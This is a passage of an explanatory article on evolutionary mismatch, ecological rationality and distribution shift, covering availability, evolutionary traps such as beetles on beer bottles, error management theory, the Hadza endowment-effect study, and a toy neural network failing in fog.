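# Evolutionary mismatch, ecological rationality and distribution mismatch in AI

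## Heuristics, biases, adaptation and training: the basic ideas

Evolutionary mismatch, ecological rationality and distribution mismatch all concern the fit between a rule for making judgments and the conditions where it is used. In evolutionary biology, a mismatch occurs when a trait that evolved in one environment does harm in a later, different one. In psychology, ecological rationality is how well a simple rule suits the environment where a person uses it. In machine learning, distribution mismatch (more often called distribution shift) is a difference between the examples developers trained a system on and the examples it processes in use.

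All of them concern the same question. If a process shaped a rule by its success in environment A, when does the rule fail in environment B, and by what standard does the result count as a failure? The process may be natural selection over thousands of generations, a person's own learning, or the training of an artificial neural network over a few weeks.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave an everyday example in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. Within any one scene the rule has some validity, since distant objects look more blurred than near ones. But haze blurs near objects too, so people often overestimate distances in poor visibility, and they often underestimate them when the air is very clear. These errors occur because the rule stays the same while the relation it depends on, between blur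 and distance, changes with the conditions.

### Availability, and what makes a bias

Psychologists call a rule of this sort a heuristic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes heuristics as simple rules of thumb for making judgments or decisions. A narrower definition, more useful for comparing people with machines, is a decision rule that ignores part of the available information. For example, judging distance by sharpness ignores information such as the weather.

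The availability heuristic, one of the most famous, is to estimate how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) set it out in detail in *Availability*. For example, a person asked about the divorce rate in her town thinks of divorces among her acquaintances, and if several occur to her at once, she answers that the rate is high. She can judge how easily instances come to mind without finishing a list of them, or even starting one. In one experiment, 42 people had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make in two minutes from nine given letters. Over sixteen such problems, the average estimates correlated at 0.96 with the number of words people actually produced. People can evidently judge, quickly and fairly accurately, how much they would find by searching their own minds.

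Repetition strengthens associations in memory, so frequent events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. The availability heuristic reverses this relation, judging frequency by ease of recall, which is why Tversky and Kahneman called availability "an ecologically valid clue". The heuristic can mislead because other things, such as fame, also make an instance easy to recall.

They tested the effect of fame directly by playing listeners a recorded list of 39 names, of which 19 belonged to very famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Some listeners then wrote down all the names they could remember, which on average included 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. A separate group of 99 only judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them chose the sex with the famous names, although it was always the smaller group.

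Another demonstration from the same paper appears in almost every textbook of cognitive psychology, but it is shakier. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V is more common as the first letter of an English word or as the third. In words of three letters or more, all five are more common in third place. Yet 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased Due to Availability?*, took up the objection that these five letters are unrepresentative. Of the 20 English consonants, 12 are more common in first place, so someone who knew only that had decent grounds for answering as the majority did. In their own German experiments, which compared the first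 position with the second, judgments generally followed the true proportions, even though other participants found words by their first letter at least as easily as by their second for every letter tested. When later researchers put the original question to 3,088 people, 1,612 leaned towards the first position and 1,476 towards the third, a detectable but tiny difference. The famous-names experiment is better evidence that ease of recall drives the judgment, because the experimenters also measured recall.

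The 80 mistaken listeners displayed a cognitive bias, which is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard. Systematic departures lean in a predictable direction, here towards the sex with the more famous names. Random errors in both directions would be noise. A standard is the rule or goal that someone uses to score a judgment. It can be logic, accurate prediction, reproductive success, or whatever the person making the judgment is trying to achieve.

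In the experiment with the names, the standard is a count, 20 against 19, and hardly anyone will dispute it. In other cases the right standard is less clear. Tversky and Kahneman supposed that seeing a house burn raises a person's estimate of the risk of fire more than reading about a fire in the newspaper does. Suppose a witness afterwards estimates the risk to her own house at ten times the true figure and buys a smoke alarm. Her estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, but she may have done rather well by her own aims, which include staying alive at modest expense. A biased judgment is therefore an error only if the standard used to measure the bias is the right one for the case.

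The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive, normative and prescriptive theories. A descriptive theory explains what judgments people make, a normative theory specifies the standard for evaluating them, and a prescriptive theory recommends how people with particular abilities ought to proceed. In its example, Peano's axioms, the formal rules that define the natural numbers, are the normative standard for addition, but they do not describe how a child adds and would be a poor way to teach addition. Similarly, an experiment can show that people judge by availability, or how easily examples come to mind, without showing what they should have done instead.

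### Adaptation and fitness

People may have the heuristics they do because natural selection favoured them. Individuals differ, offspring tend to inherit the differences, and some differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Fitness is roughly the number of surviving offspring that bearers of a trait can expect to leave in a given environment, compared with those who lack it. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised the fitness of the ancestors who had it.

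A small reproductive advantage can make a rare trait common. Suppose 1 percent of a population carries a trait, and carriers leave 5 percent more offspring than the rest. For simplicity, suppose also that offspring always inherit the trait and that luck plays no part. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 5 percent each generation. After a hundred generations it has grown about 131-fold, from 1:99 to roughly 131:99, and carriers make up about 57 percent of the population.

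Two features of this process matter for judgment. First, fitness is relative to an environment, so the calculation holds only while the conditions that gave the 5 percent advantage persist. Calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its history, so an adaptation can be useless or harmful today, and a useful trait need not be an adaptation. Second, selection favors a trait only for its effect on the number of offspring. *Adaptive rationality* (Haselton, Bryant and colleagues, 2009) uses this point to argue against the assumption that minds evolved to find the truth. On its view, truth matters to selection only so far as it contributes to survival and reproduction, and a fast approximation can beat an accurate answer that takes too much time or effort to reach.

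Selection is also constrained, because it works with random mutations and has to build on existing structures. Haselton and colleagues cite the human retina, which is back to front and leaves a blind spot in each eye. They think such clear flaws are rare compared with systems that work well.

Not every rule people use came from selection, either. Tversky and Kahneman credited availability to lifelong experience, which teaches each person that instances of large classes come to mind faster than instances of small ones. Evolution presumably supplied the memory, but what a person finds easy to recall depends on the life she has led. For availability, "environment A" might therefore mean the world of distant ancestors, the person's last thirty years, or some mixture.

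### Training a neural network

There is less doubt about where a trained network's rule came from. An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It receives an input, such as a photograph, as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, such as an estimated distance. Before training, the weights are more or less random, so the output is useless.

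Training means adjusting the weights. Developers choose a loss, a formula that turns the gap between the actual and desired outputs into a single number, where lower is better. A procedure called gradient descent then works out which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. It repeats this over very many examples.

A toy network with one weight, *w*, is enough to show the arithmetic. Let it estimate distance by multiplying *w* by the blur of an object in a photograph. The training photographs all come from clear days: an object 100 metres away has a blur of 1, and an object 200 metres away has a blur of 2. Take the loss to be the average squared error:

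L(w) = ½ [(w − 100)² + (2w − 200)²]

If *w* starts at 60, the estimates are 60 and 120 metres and the loss is 4,000. The slope of the loss there is −200, so raising *w* will lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises *w* by 20, to 80, and the loss drops to 1,000. The next step brings *w* to 90 and the loss to 250. Further steps bring *w* closer to 100, where both estimates are exact and the loss is zero.

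When the finished network is used in fog that doubles every blur, it estimates that the object at 100 metres is 200 metres away and the one at 200 metres is 400 metres away. The same formula gives a loss of 25,000 on these photographs. The network overestimates distances in fog for much the same reason that people overestimate them in haze.

The training distribution is the mix of examples that developers train a network on, including how often each kind occurs. Here it consists of clear days. Deployment is the use of the network after training, usually with the weights fixed, so the toy network could run in fog for a year without learning from it. Developers test networks on examples held back from training, but if those photographs also come from clear days, the test won't show how the network performs in fog. The loss is also a standard, and an unusually explicit one because somebody wrote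 it down, but it may not match what the user wants. A driver in fog wants to know how far away the next car is, which a score on clear-day photographs doesn't measure.

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers train its weights, often many billions of them, in several stages, each with its own examples and its own score. In pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next in a very large body of text. In instruction and preference training, they adjust the weights further using sample answers to requests and people's judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning on graded tasks, the model attempts problems such as mathematics or programming exercises, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of output that scored well more probable. Everything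 after pretraining is called post-training.

### Three positions on human biases

Nobody kept comparable records for the human mind, and researchers disagree about what its biases amount to.

One position is that biases are flaws. Haselton and colleagues, who reject this position, say that psychologists generally take a wrong answer in an experiment to reveal a real defect in the mind, perhaps caused by limited capacity. Tversky and Kahneman only partly fit the position, since in their 1974 article they call heuristics "quite useful" in general and criticize only the severe errors that heuristics sometimes produce.

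On another view, biases come from adaptations that helped our ancestors but now cause errors because conditions have changed. Haselton and colleagues explain some biases this way but attribute others to artificial experiments.

The remaining position is that many biases are not errors. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) argues that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory, and that researchers classified them as errors by applying too narrow a standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gigerenzer's school and Tversky and Kahneman's both accept that heuristics are biased, but disagree over whether the bias is a sign of irrationality.

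The same position need not apply to every case. The listener who misjudges a list of celebrities may have a faulty sense of number, or she may have a sound rule that fails because recordings have made fame independent of how often she has met someone. Neither explanation fits a person who says that K is more common at the start of a word, if he knew only that most consonants are more common there.

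## Evolutionary mismatch: what it is and what it takes to show it

Anyone who explains a bias as a mismatch makes a claim about the past as well as the present, so showing that people do badly at something today is not enough. Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, state the claim in three terms: a trait (T), the ancestral environment where the trait evolved (E1), and a different environment (E2) where the trait does harm it did not do in E1.

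Lloyd and colleagues' clearest case comes from 2010 experiments by Horváth and colleagues on insects that lay their eggs in water. Some of these insects also lay on solar panels, where the offspring cannot survive. Horváth and colleagues suspected that the insects find water by its polarized reflection, meaning light whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction. They measured the reflections from panels and from water, and found that the panels gave the stronger signal. When several species were given a choice, they preferred the panels. White borders that do not polarize light made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive. In this case, T is attraction to polarized reflections, E1 is a landscape where such reflections come from water, and E2 is a landscape with solar panels and glass buildings. The border result is the most important evidence because it shows which feature of E2 misleads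 the insects.

The trait need not have been useful in E1. Birds on remote islands often evolve to be unafraid of mammals. Fearlessness may have helped them by leaving more time for other activities. Or it may have made no difference, so that mutations reducing fear accumulated without selection removing them, as happens with sight in cave animals. Either way, fearlessness becomes a mismatch once mammalian predators reach the island. A human bias could likewise be a mismatch even if it was never useful.

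### What a researcher has to show

Lloyd and colleagues ask for evidence on each term and for a mechanism that connects them. The table compares the insects with a much harder case, atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits that hardens the arteries.

| | What to show | Insects on solar panels | Atherosclerosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Which population evolved in E1 and now lives in E2 | The whole species, as a simplification | Perhaps the small group that left Africa some 60,000 years ago, perhaps a regional population with its own long-standing diet |
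| Trait | A measurable property that offspring inherit | Attraction to polarized reflections | Unclear: the disease may not have existed in E1, so T must be some older set of traits that produces it now |
| E1 | The trait existed there; if it was an adaptation, how it raised fitness | Ponds and lakes, which are still available for study | An earlier diet, but it is uncertain which |
| E2 | The trait goes with harm, and by what mechanism | Insects lay on panels because the reflection resembles that of water | Suspects include too much fat and carbohydrate, and compounds in grain or milk |

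Few hypotheses satisfy every row, and Lloyd and colleagues treat support as a matter of degree. For atherosclerosis, they cite a comparison between Westerners and Trobriand Islanders in Melanesia, who eat a largely pre-agricultural diet. Westerners with unusually few fatty deposits have about as many as the worst-affected islanders. Something in the Western environment is probably responsible, but the islanders differ from Westerners in much besides food. Trials that vary one part of the diet at a time would be better evidence.

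Harm in a new environment can also have causes other than mismatch. Towards the end of the Second World War, the Netherlands went through a seven-month famine imposed by Germany. People who were in the womb during the famine later had more diet-related disease than people born earlier or later. Hunger may simply have damaged their development. Alternatively, a fetus may adjust its metabolism to the food supply it experiences. That would work well where scarcity before birth predicts scarcity afterwards, but these children grew up with plenty of food. Only the second explanation involves a mismatch. According to Lloyd and colleagues, later research supports it, but the association between famine and disease alone is consistent with both.

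Psychological cases often remain at this stage. *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) describes two accounts of depression after childbirth. The first treats it as a mismatch, because modern mothers often lack the sunlight, exercise and help from relatives that used to keep depressive symptoms in check. The second treats it as an adaptation that reduces a mother's investment in a child when conditions are poor. The paper reports that correlational studies support both accounts.

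### Harm to fitness and harm to well-being

"Harm" usually means lower fitness, but Lloyd and colleagues also count harm to welfare. A disease of old age may make people miserable while hardly reducing the number of children they have. Selection will hardly act against it, so it may persist for a very long time.

Either kind of harm can occur without the other, and Li and colleagues classify cases by both. Eating a lot of processed sugar lowers fitness and is bad for the person. Contraception also lowers fitness, but it is good for people who do not want children. Favouring relatives over better-qualified candidates in a business can raise fitness but have undesirable results. Internet dating benefits sought-after people on both counts by giving them a wider choice of partners. Whether contraception counts as a failure therefore depends on whether we judge it by reproductive success or by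 the aims of the people who use it.

Lloyd and colleagues require a mismatch to be harmful. Li and colleagues disagree, holding that evidence of harm is interesting but unnecessary when the inputs to a mechanism have changed. That makes the concept very broad, since modern conditions have changed the inputs to many mechanisms that still work well. The narrower usage is better for explaining errors. Li and Van Vugt later moved towards it in a paper with De Vries. *Nudging evolutionary mismatched behaviors* (2020) requires at least a persuasive case that the mismatch affects health or well-being. For sweet and fatty food, a researcher must show not only that people prefer crisps to fruit, but also that the preference makes them ill and that the illness is much rarer among hunter-gatherers.

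### Changed inputs and changed consequences

A trait can become harmful in a new environment without changing. Li and colleagues treat a psychological mechanism as a decision rule that takes cues as input and produces behaviour as output. Their example is a rule to eat whatever tastes sweetest. When the choices are fruit, yams and honey, the rule selects food with useful calories and nutrients. In a shop that sells fizzy drinks, the same rule leads to too many calories and few nutrients.

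This is a change of input, in which a cue can become more intense, disappear or be replaced by an imitation. Li and colleagues suggest that photographs of models work as imitations. In experiments, men who had just seen ten pictures of attractive women reported less commitment to their partners, perhaps because their minds treated the pictures as women they might meet.

Alternatively, the input can stay the same while the consequences of the output change. Van Vugt and colleagues argue that people prefer tall, physically strong leaders because leaders once had to head hunts and fights. Voters today can judge height as well as ever, but height may no longer have much to do with the job. Van Vugt and colleagues have yet to show that such leaders are in fact bad for their followers, and they acknowledge this by raising the question themselves.

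### The human ancestral environment

For human traits, E1 is called the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", a term the psychologist John Bowlby coined in 1969. Many writers use it to mean a particular place and period. For the more specialized human traits, Van Vugt and colleagues place it on the African savannah, where the human lineage evolved over several million years. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, similarly describe the mind as a set of information-processing machines that natural selection designed to solve the problems of hunter-gatherers.

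Tooby and Cosmides had already defined the ancestral environment more carefully in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), as a statistical composite of the selection pressures that produced a particular adaptation, rather than a place or a date. The composite weights each pressure by how often it occurred and how much it affected reproduction.

The weighting matters because rare events can dominate the composite. Suppose that people who hoard food leave 2 percent fewer offspring than others in nine generations out of ten, because hoarding takes effort, but 50 percent more in the tenth, when there is a famine. With the same simplifications as in the earlier example of selection, the ratio of hoarders to others changes over ten generations by a factor of 0.98⁹ × 1.5, or about 1.25. Hoarding spreads even though it does slight harm in most generations. A researcher who finds that hoarding does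 harm today may therefore have discovered a mismatch, or may only have observed a generation without a famine.

Some biologists doubted that explaining present behaviour required reference to the past. Austin Hughes, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote, thought it methodologically weak to explain such behaviour by past advantages, and wanted to explain it by its present contribution to fitness. Tooby and Cosmides reply that selection has no foresight. An organism's genes are fixed at conception, so later events can influence which genes become common in future but cannot explain why the organism has the genes it has. If a behaviour still raises fitness, it does so because present conditions happen to resemble past ones in the respects that matter. This reply seems right, and it limits what modern data can establish. Comparing how many children people have with and without a trait provides evidence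 about E2, but little about E1 unless the two environments are alike in the relevant way.

The anthropologist Robert Foley raised a different objection, that there was no single ancestral environment to be adapted to. Over several million years, human ancestors occupied many habitats and lived in several ways. This is a serious objection to the savannah version. The composite allows for this variation, since a weighted average does not require uniform conditions. Lloyd and colleagues likewise say that a trait can evolve because of its net effect, even if it was a disadvantage at some times and places.

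The anthropologist William Irons proposed in 1998 to replace the single environment with an "adaptively relevant environment" for each trait, meaning the features of the surroundings that the trait depends on to function. Different traits have different histories. Lloyd and colleagues mention genes for appetite so old that people share them with nematode worms, while other features of human digestion may date from the first farmers. Strictly defined, the composite is also specific to one adaptation, so Irons's point applies mainly to people who speak of "the" ancestral environment as if it were the same for every trait. His point also implies that the general strangeness of modern life is not evidence of a mismatch, because a city differs from a savannah in thousands of ways and most of them may be irrelevant to a given trait.

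Both critics also pointed to evolution since the end of the hunter-gatherer period. Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after infancy. In some human populations adults keep it, and according to Lloyd and colleagues this trait evolved at least twice, in Europe and in Africa, through different genetic changes. Tooby and Cosmides's definition allows for such cases, because it extends the relevant past up to one generation ago. The philosopher David Buller quotes a stronger claim that Cosmides and her co-authors made in 1992, that humans probably did not evolve complex adaptations even to agriculture. That claim is harder to defend, but lactose tolerance doesn't refute it, since selection only had to prolong an ability that infants already had.

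Whether 10,000 years, or about 400 generations of 25 years, is long enough depends on the strength of selection. In the simple model above, a trait that starts at 1 percent of the population and gives a 5 percent advantage becomes nearly universal in that time. With a 0.1 percent advantage, it reaches only about 1.5 percent. A complex adaptation would also need many separate mutations, and each has to arise before selection can spread it. The short time since farming began therefore makes new complex adaptations unlikely, but it does not show that people's simpler traits have stayed the same.

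The composite survives these objections but becomes less useful. Archaeologists can't excavate a weighted average of the pressures on one trait as they could a savannah, and a theorist who is already sure that the trait is an adaptation can usually imagine pressures that fit. Researchers can instead look for independent evidence by comparing related species, recreating the supposed old conditions in an experiment, or studying living populations whose way of life is closer to the past. Van Vugt and colleagues warn, however, that the few remaining hunter-gatherer societies have been in contact with modern ones for some time. Habits of judgment leave no fossils, so the evidence about E1 will often be the weakest part of the case for a mismatch.

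### Evolutionary traps

Biologists who study wild animals have a narrower model that is easier to test. An animal cannot directly observe how many offspring a habitat or a mate will bring it, so it relies on a cue, an observable feature that was associated with good outcomes in the past. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, define an evolutionary trap as a case where the cue no longer predicts a good outcome, typically because people have suddenly altered the environment. The animal still follows the cue, and it survives or reproduces less well as a result. When the decision is about where to live, they call it an ecological trap. In the most severe cases, according to Robertson and Blumstein (2019), animals prefer the option that is worst for their fitness.

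In the best-known trap, male jewel beetles try to mate with empty beer bottles. Two biologists noticed this in September 1981 by a road near Dongara in Western Australia. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggest that the colour of the glass and the light reflected from small bumps on it attracted the males. Female beetles are large, golden brown and covered in dimples. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) describes a test the two biologists ran. They stood four bottles on open ground, and two had attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed them.

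The bottles were dry, so the beer did not attract the beetles. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER* reports that wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles, which supports the idea that colour was one of the cues. Six beetles is a small sample, though, and the effect on the species is even less certain. KUNC reports that the bottles reduced the beetle population and that the brewers then removed the bumps, but Scientific American says that nobody had studied the effect on the population. There is better evidence of harm to individual males. In an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalled ants dragging beetles off the bottles and pieces of many beetles lying on the ground nearby.

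A little arithmetic shows when a cue becomes a trap. Suppose that acting on the cue gains 1 unit of fitness if the cue is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, while ignoring it gains and loses nothing. Let *p* be the reliability of the cue, meaning the proportion of occasions when the cue is present and acting on it is right. The expected gain from acting is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2 = 3*p* − 2

which is positive only if *p* is above 2/3. At a reliability of 0.9, acting gains 0.7 on average. At 0.4 it loses 0.8.

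If a patch of ground has 20 shiny brown objects and 18 of them are female beetles, a male that approaches all of them alike has a reliability of 0.9. Adding seven bottles lowers this to 18 out of 27, exactly the break-even point, and adding 25 instead lowers it to 18 out of 45, or 0.4, even though the male's rule has not changed. If he prefers bottles to females, it takes fewer bottles to lower his reliability by the same amount.

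Whether acting is worthwhile depends on the consequences as well as the reliability. If a correct response gains *G* and a mistaken one loses *L*, acting is worthwhile only when *p* is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). Gwynne pointed out in the Live Science interview that males use few resources to make sperm, so a mistaken mating usually does them little harm. If *G* is 1 and *L* is only 0.1, the threshold is about 0.09, and approaching every shiny brown object is still worthwhile at a reliability of 0.4. That may be why the males are so undiscriminating. But a male that clings to a bottle until ants kill him loses far more. If *L* is 10, the threshold is about 0.91, and the rule fails even at the old reliability of 0.9. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the two causes that Li and colleagues distinguish. Changed inputs lower *p*, while changed consequences alter *G* or *L*, and either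 change can make a beneficial rule harmful.

Traps can also involve doing too little. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* lists animals that neglect good habitat or avoid safe places that look dangerous, along with others that eat toxic food or fail to flee a new predator. Neglect is probably harder to notice because an animal that stays away from a good site leaves no remains there.

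Selection may not correct the rule in time. Newly hatched sea turtles find the sea by crawling towards the light it reflects, and the lights of beach houses draw them inland, where they die. Lloyd and colleagues note that selection against this response is very strong, but that the population may still go extinct before the response changes. In the meantime, people can shield the lights or carry the hatchlings to the water.

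## The argument that human biases are adaptations to past conditions

Van Vugt and colleagues suggest that many cognitive biases may arise because people apply evolved intuitions to new kinds of problem, such as judging the risk of flying. Two possible examples are loss aversion, which is weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and the sunk cost fallacy, which is persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it. They acknowledge that mismatch is still a working hypothesis in many cases.

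Impatience about money shows what the hypothesis has to assume. Some people would rather have $10 today than $12 tomorrow, though no bank pays 20 percent interest overnight. Explaining their choice as a mismatch takes four premises:

1. The preference comes from a mechanism that natural selection produced.
2. The mechanism did well in the ancestral environment, where a person who waited might die before she could collect.
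3. The present environment differs in the relevant respect: most people can expect to be alive next week, and most debtors pay.
4. That difference produces the error.

Some evidence suggests that selection can tie patience to the risk of death. Haselton and colleagues describe an experiment on parasitic wasps, which risk dying in thunderstorms. When experimenters lowered the air pressure as if a storm were coming, the wasps laid more eggs in poor sites instead of searching for better ones. Men also become more impatient about money after seeing attractive women, perhaps because a mating opportunity calls for immediate action. But a constant daily risk of death can't explain a common reversal, in which the same person takes $10 today over $11 tomorrow but prefers $11 in 366 days to $10 in 365. The extra day carries the same risk in both choices.

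The premise that natural selection produced these biases is open to doubt, even where the rest of the argument holds. *Rethinking Cognitive Biases*, a preprint, accepts that many biases are mismatches but attributes them to strategies that people learn from their culture, rather than to fixed products of evolution. A rule learned this way under old conditions can fail under new ones, just as an evolved rule can.

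### Heuristics and artefacts

Haselton and colleagues sort apparent biases by cause. Some are side effects of useful heuristics, some come from "error management", which favours less harmful mistakes over more harmful ones, and some are artefacts of the experiment. The categories overlap, and a bias in any of them need not be a mismatch.

Hindsight bias, for example, leads people to remember rating an election winner's chances higher than they said before the result. Haselton and colleagues treat this as a side effect of updating memory with new information. If so, people would have made the same error in ancestral environments, and explaining it doesn't require a change in the environment.

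A foraging game comes closer to meeting all four premises. Wilke and colleagues asked participants to collect items from patches on a computer and decide when to leave each patch as it ran out. In different versions, the items were spread evenly, at random, or in clumps (a few rich patches among many poor ones). Participants used rules suited to clumps in every version. Haselton and colleagues explain this by noting that wild plants and animals mostly occur in clumps, and they explain the belief in winning streaks similarly. On this account, the game is the new environment, and the old rule leads participants to collect fewer items. However, people also find clumps in their own lives, such as in orchards and shops, so they could have learned the rule without inheriting it.

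Some apparent biases are artefacts of experiments that pose a problem in an unnatural form or score it by a questionable standard. Haselton and colleagues classify some errors with percentages as artefacts, because people often do better when they receive the same information as counts. They also include impatience, because natural selection does not favour people for maximizing money. In such cases, the unfamiliar environment may be only the experiment itself. If the error harms nobody outside the laboratory, it is not a mismatch in the narrower sense that requires harm.

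### Error management

Error management theory gives the most precise account of how a bias could have raised fitness. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) derive it from signal detection theory, the mathematics of distinguishing a signal from noise.

Consider a walker who sees something long and thin in the grass. If she jumps back from a stick, she makes a false alarm, which costs *F*. If she walks on and the object is a snake, she makes a miss, which costs *M*. Let *p* be the probability that it is a snake, and measure both costs against what the right response would have brought. The threshold follows as it did for the beetles, with the gain from a correct response now counted as the cost of missing it. Jumping has the lower expected cost when

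*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If missing a snake is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, a person should jump at anything with more than a 5 percent chance of being a snake.

Following this rule can mean making more mistakes. Suppose that 10 of every 100 such objects are snakes and that she cannot tell them from sticks. Always jumping leads to 90 mistakes and a total loss of 90, while never jumping leads to only 10 mistakes but a total loss of 190.

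In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) write the threshold as 1/(1 + *z*), where *z* is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. A small difference between the losses has a large effect on the threshold, which is 0.5 when they are equal and 0.25 when the loss from a miss is three times as large. Raising *z* from 19 to 99 only lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01.

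Haselton and Nettle state the rule in terms of how strong the evidence is. If there are nine sticks to every snake and a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the walker should jump even when the evidence fits a stick five times better than a snake. They call a person unbiased if she jumps whenever the evidence fits a snake better than a stick. McKay and Efferson point out that this is right only if snakes and sticks are equally common. If there are nine sticks to every snake and both errors are equally harmful, a walker who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should jump only when the evidence fits a snake at least nine times better than a stick.

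One application is to hearing. In Neuhoff's experiments with loudspeakers moving on cables, listeners perceived sounds of rising intensity as approaching faster than matched sounds of falling intensity, and as closer when both were at the same distance. Preparing too early for an approaching object wastes a little time, but preparing too late could be fatal. Another application is to courtship. Haselton and Nettle argue that men overestimate women's sexual interest because male ancestors lost more offspring through missed opportunities than through rejections. Women should underestimate men's willingness to commit, because female ancestors risked raising a child alone.

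The walker's ancestors also jumped at sticks, and the habit benefited them because it helped them avoid snakes. It becomes a mismatch only if the harm from errors has changed and the threshold has not. If antivenom reduces the harm of a miss from 19 to 4, the best threshold rises to 0.2, and someone who still jumps at 0.05 jumps more often than is good for her.

### Biased action and biased belief

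The threshold is a rule for action, and a person can follow it while holding accurate beliefs. The walker may know that the object has only a 6 percent chance of being a snake and jump anyway. McKay and Efferson argue that Haselton and Nettle obscure this by defining a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, a walker who jumps believes the object is a snake, even if she thinks it is probably a stick.

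McKay and Efferson give the example of the actor George Clooney in a singles bar. Suppose that 2 percent of women would welcome his advances, that he knows this, and that, given what he stands to gain and lose, it is worth approaching any woman whose chance of being interested is above 1 percent. He will approach every woman he meets, and 98 percent of them will slap him. His behaviour is extremely lopsided, but his beliefs are accurate. Ordinary expected utility theory, which weighs each outcome by its probability, already recommends what he does.

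False beliefs may even do worse than accurate ones. A listener who knows exactly when an approaching object will arrive can start preparing early, and so gets the safety margin without a false belief. A false belief is an advantage only if the accurate one is unavailable, perhaps because the brain tissue it requires would use too much energy. McKay and Efferson think that error management needs this assumption and that Haselton and Nettle leave it out.

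The objection seems right, and it makes the evidence harder to interpret. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a man who approaches many women overestimates their interest, cares very little about rejection, or thinks that rejection won't embarrass him in this particular bar. McKay and Dennett surveyed candidates for false beliefs that evolved because they were useful, and accepted only positive illusions, such as exaggerated confidence in one's own chances of success.

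Present incentives can also lead people to favour one kind of error over another without any evolved bias. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, combined a mathematical model with an experiment. Both supported the conclusion that when one error has more serious consequences than another, people make the less serious error more often to avoid the other. In the model, an inherited bias could distort beliefs, but beliefs often still moved in the right direction unless the bias was strong.

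### The endowment effect among the Hadza

The endowment effect is the tendency to value things more because one owns them. In an experiment by Knetsch, some people received a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar, and each could swap for the other item. About 90 percent of both groups kept what they had, although people who were given neither and chose between the two split about evenly. The standard explanation is loss aversion, meaning that people count giving up the mug as a loss, which outweighs the gain of the chocolate.

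Theorists had proposed evolutionary origins for the endowment effect, but Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues knew of no empirical tests when they wrote *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2014). They looked for the effect among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers who live around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania. Hadza camps have about 30 members and move every four to six weeks. People own little besides clothes, knives, bows and arrows. They share food almost equally, and someone with two knives can expect others to demand one.

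Some Hadza had much more contact with outsiders than others. Near the village of Mangola, about one tourist car a week arrived in the high season of 1995, and 10 to 20 a week in 2010. The Hadza there sold bows and arrows to tourists and bought food and alcohol in the village. Elsewhere around the lake, a visitor could spend days looking for a camp, so tourists rarely came. Since geography largely determined who met tourists, the researchers could compare two groups with the same ancestry and much the same culture.

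They tested 91 adults from eight camps, 46 in the exposed area and 45 in the isolated one. Each person received a packet of biscuits and could exchange it for another flavour, then received a plastic lighter and could exchange it for another colour. In one version, the experimenter handed over the item before offering the exchange. In the other, she tossed a coin in front of the participant to assign the item, and left both items on the ground until the participant had chosen. The coin toss made it clear that the assignment was random, and leaving the items on the ground made trading as easy as keeping.

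People with no special attachment to an item they received at random should trade it about half the time. The isolated Hadza traded 53 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 43 to 64 percent), while the exposed Hadza traded only 25 percent (16 to 34 percent).

Possessive people might have moved to Mangola, but this could explain the whole difference only if nearly all of them had moved. That is unlikely, because only 3.8 percent of the social ties that an earlier survey recorded among the exposed camps and the isolated camps west of the lake connected the two areas. Unfamiliarity with the goods is also an unconvincing explanation, because people farther from the village should then have traded more, but distance made no clear difference within each area.

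*Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013) gives results for each item and procedure, which are less clear-cut than the averages. When the experimenter handed over the item, isolated Hadza traded 59 percent of the time and exposed Hadza 27 percent. With the stricter coin-toss procedure, the figures were 44 and 23 percent, a smaller and statistically weaker difference. Only 5 of the 16 isolated people who received a lighter by coin toss exchanged it (31 percent). This is close to the rate in the exposed camps, but it could easily be due to chance in so small a group. Exposure also varied by camp rather than by person, and only three camps were exposed, so something else about those camps could have affected the result.

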